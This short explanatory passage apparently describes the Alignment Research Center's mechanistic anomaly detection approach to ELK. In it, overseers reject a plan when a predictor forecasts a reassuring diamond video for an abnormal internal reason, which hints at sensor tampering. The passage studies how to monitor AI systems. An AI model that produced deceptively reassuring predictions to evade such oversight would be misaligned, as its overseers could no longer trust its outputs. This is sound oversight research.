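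Overseers may also be able to inspect the predictor without translating it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* looks for an explanation, based on the predictor's internal workings, of why it predicts that the diamond will stay in view. In ordinary cases the explanation might be that objects stay where they are unless something moves them. If the predictor forecast the same reassuring video for a different reason under a new plan, the overseers could reject the plan without knowing what any of the predictor's states meant. Alignment Research Center does not yet have an adequate account of what such an explanation would be. The overseers would also need ordinary cases in which they were sure that the diamond was safe.
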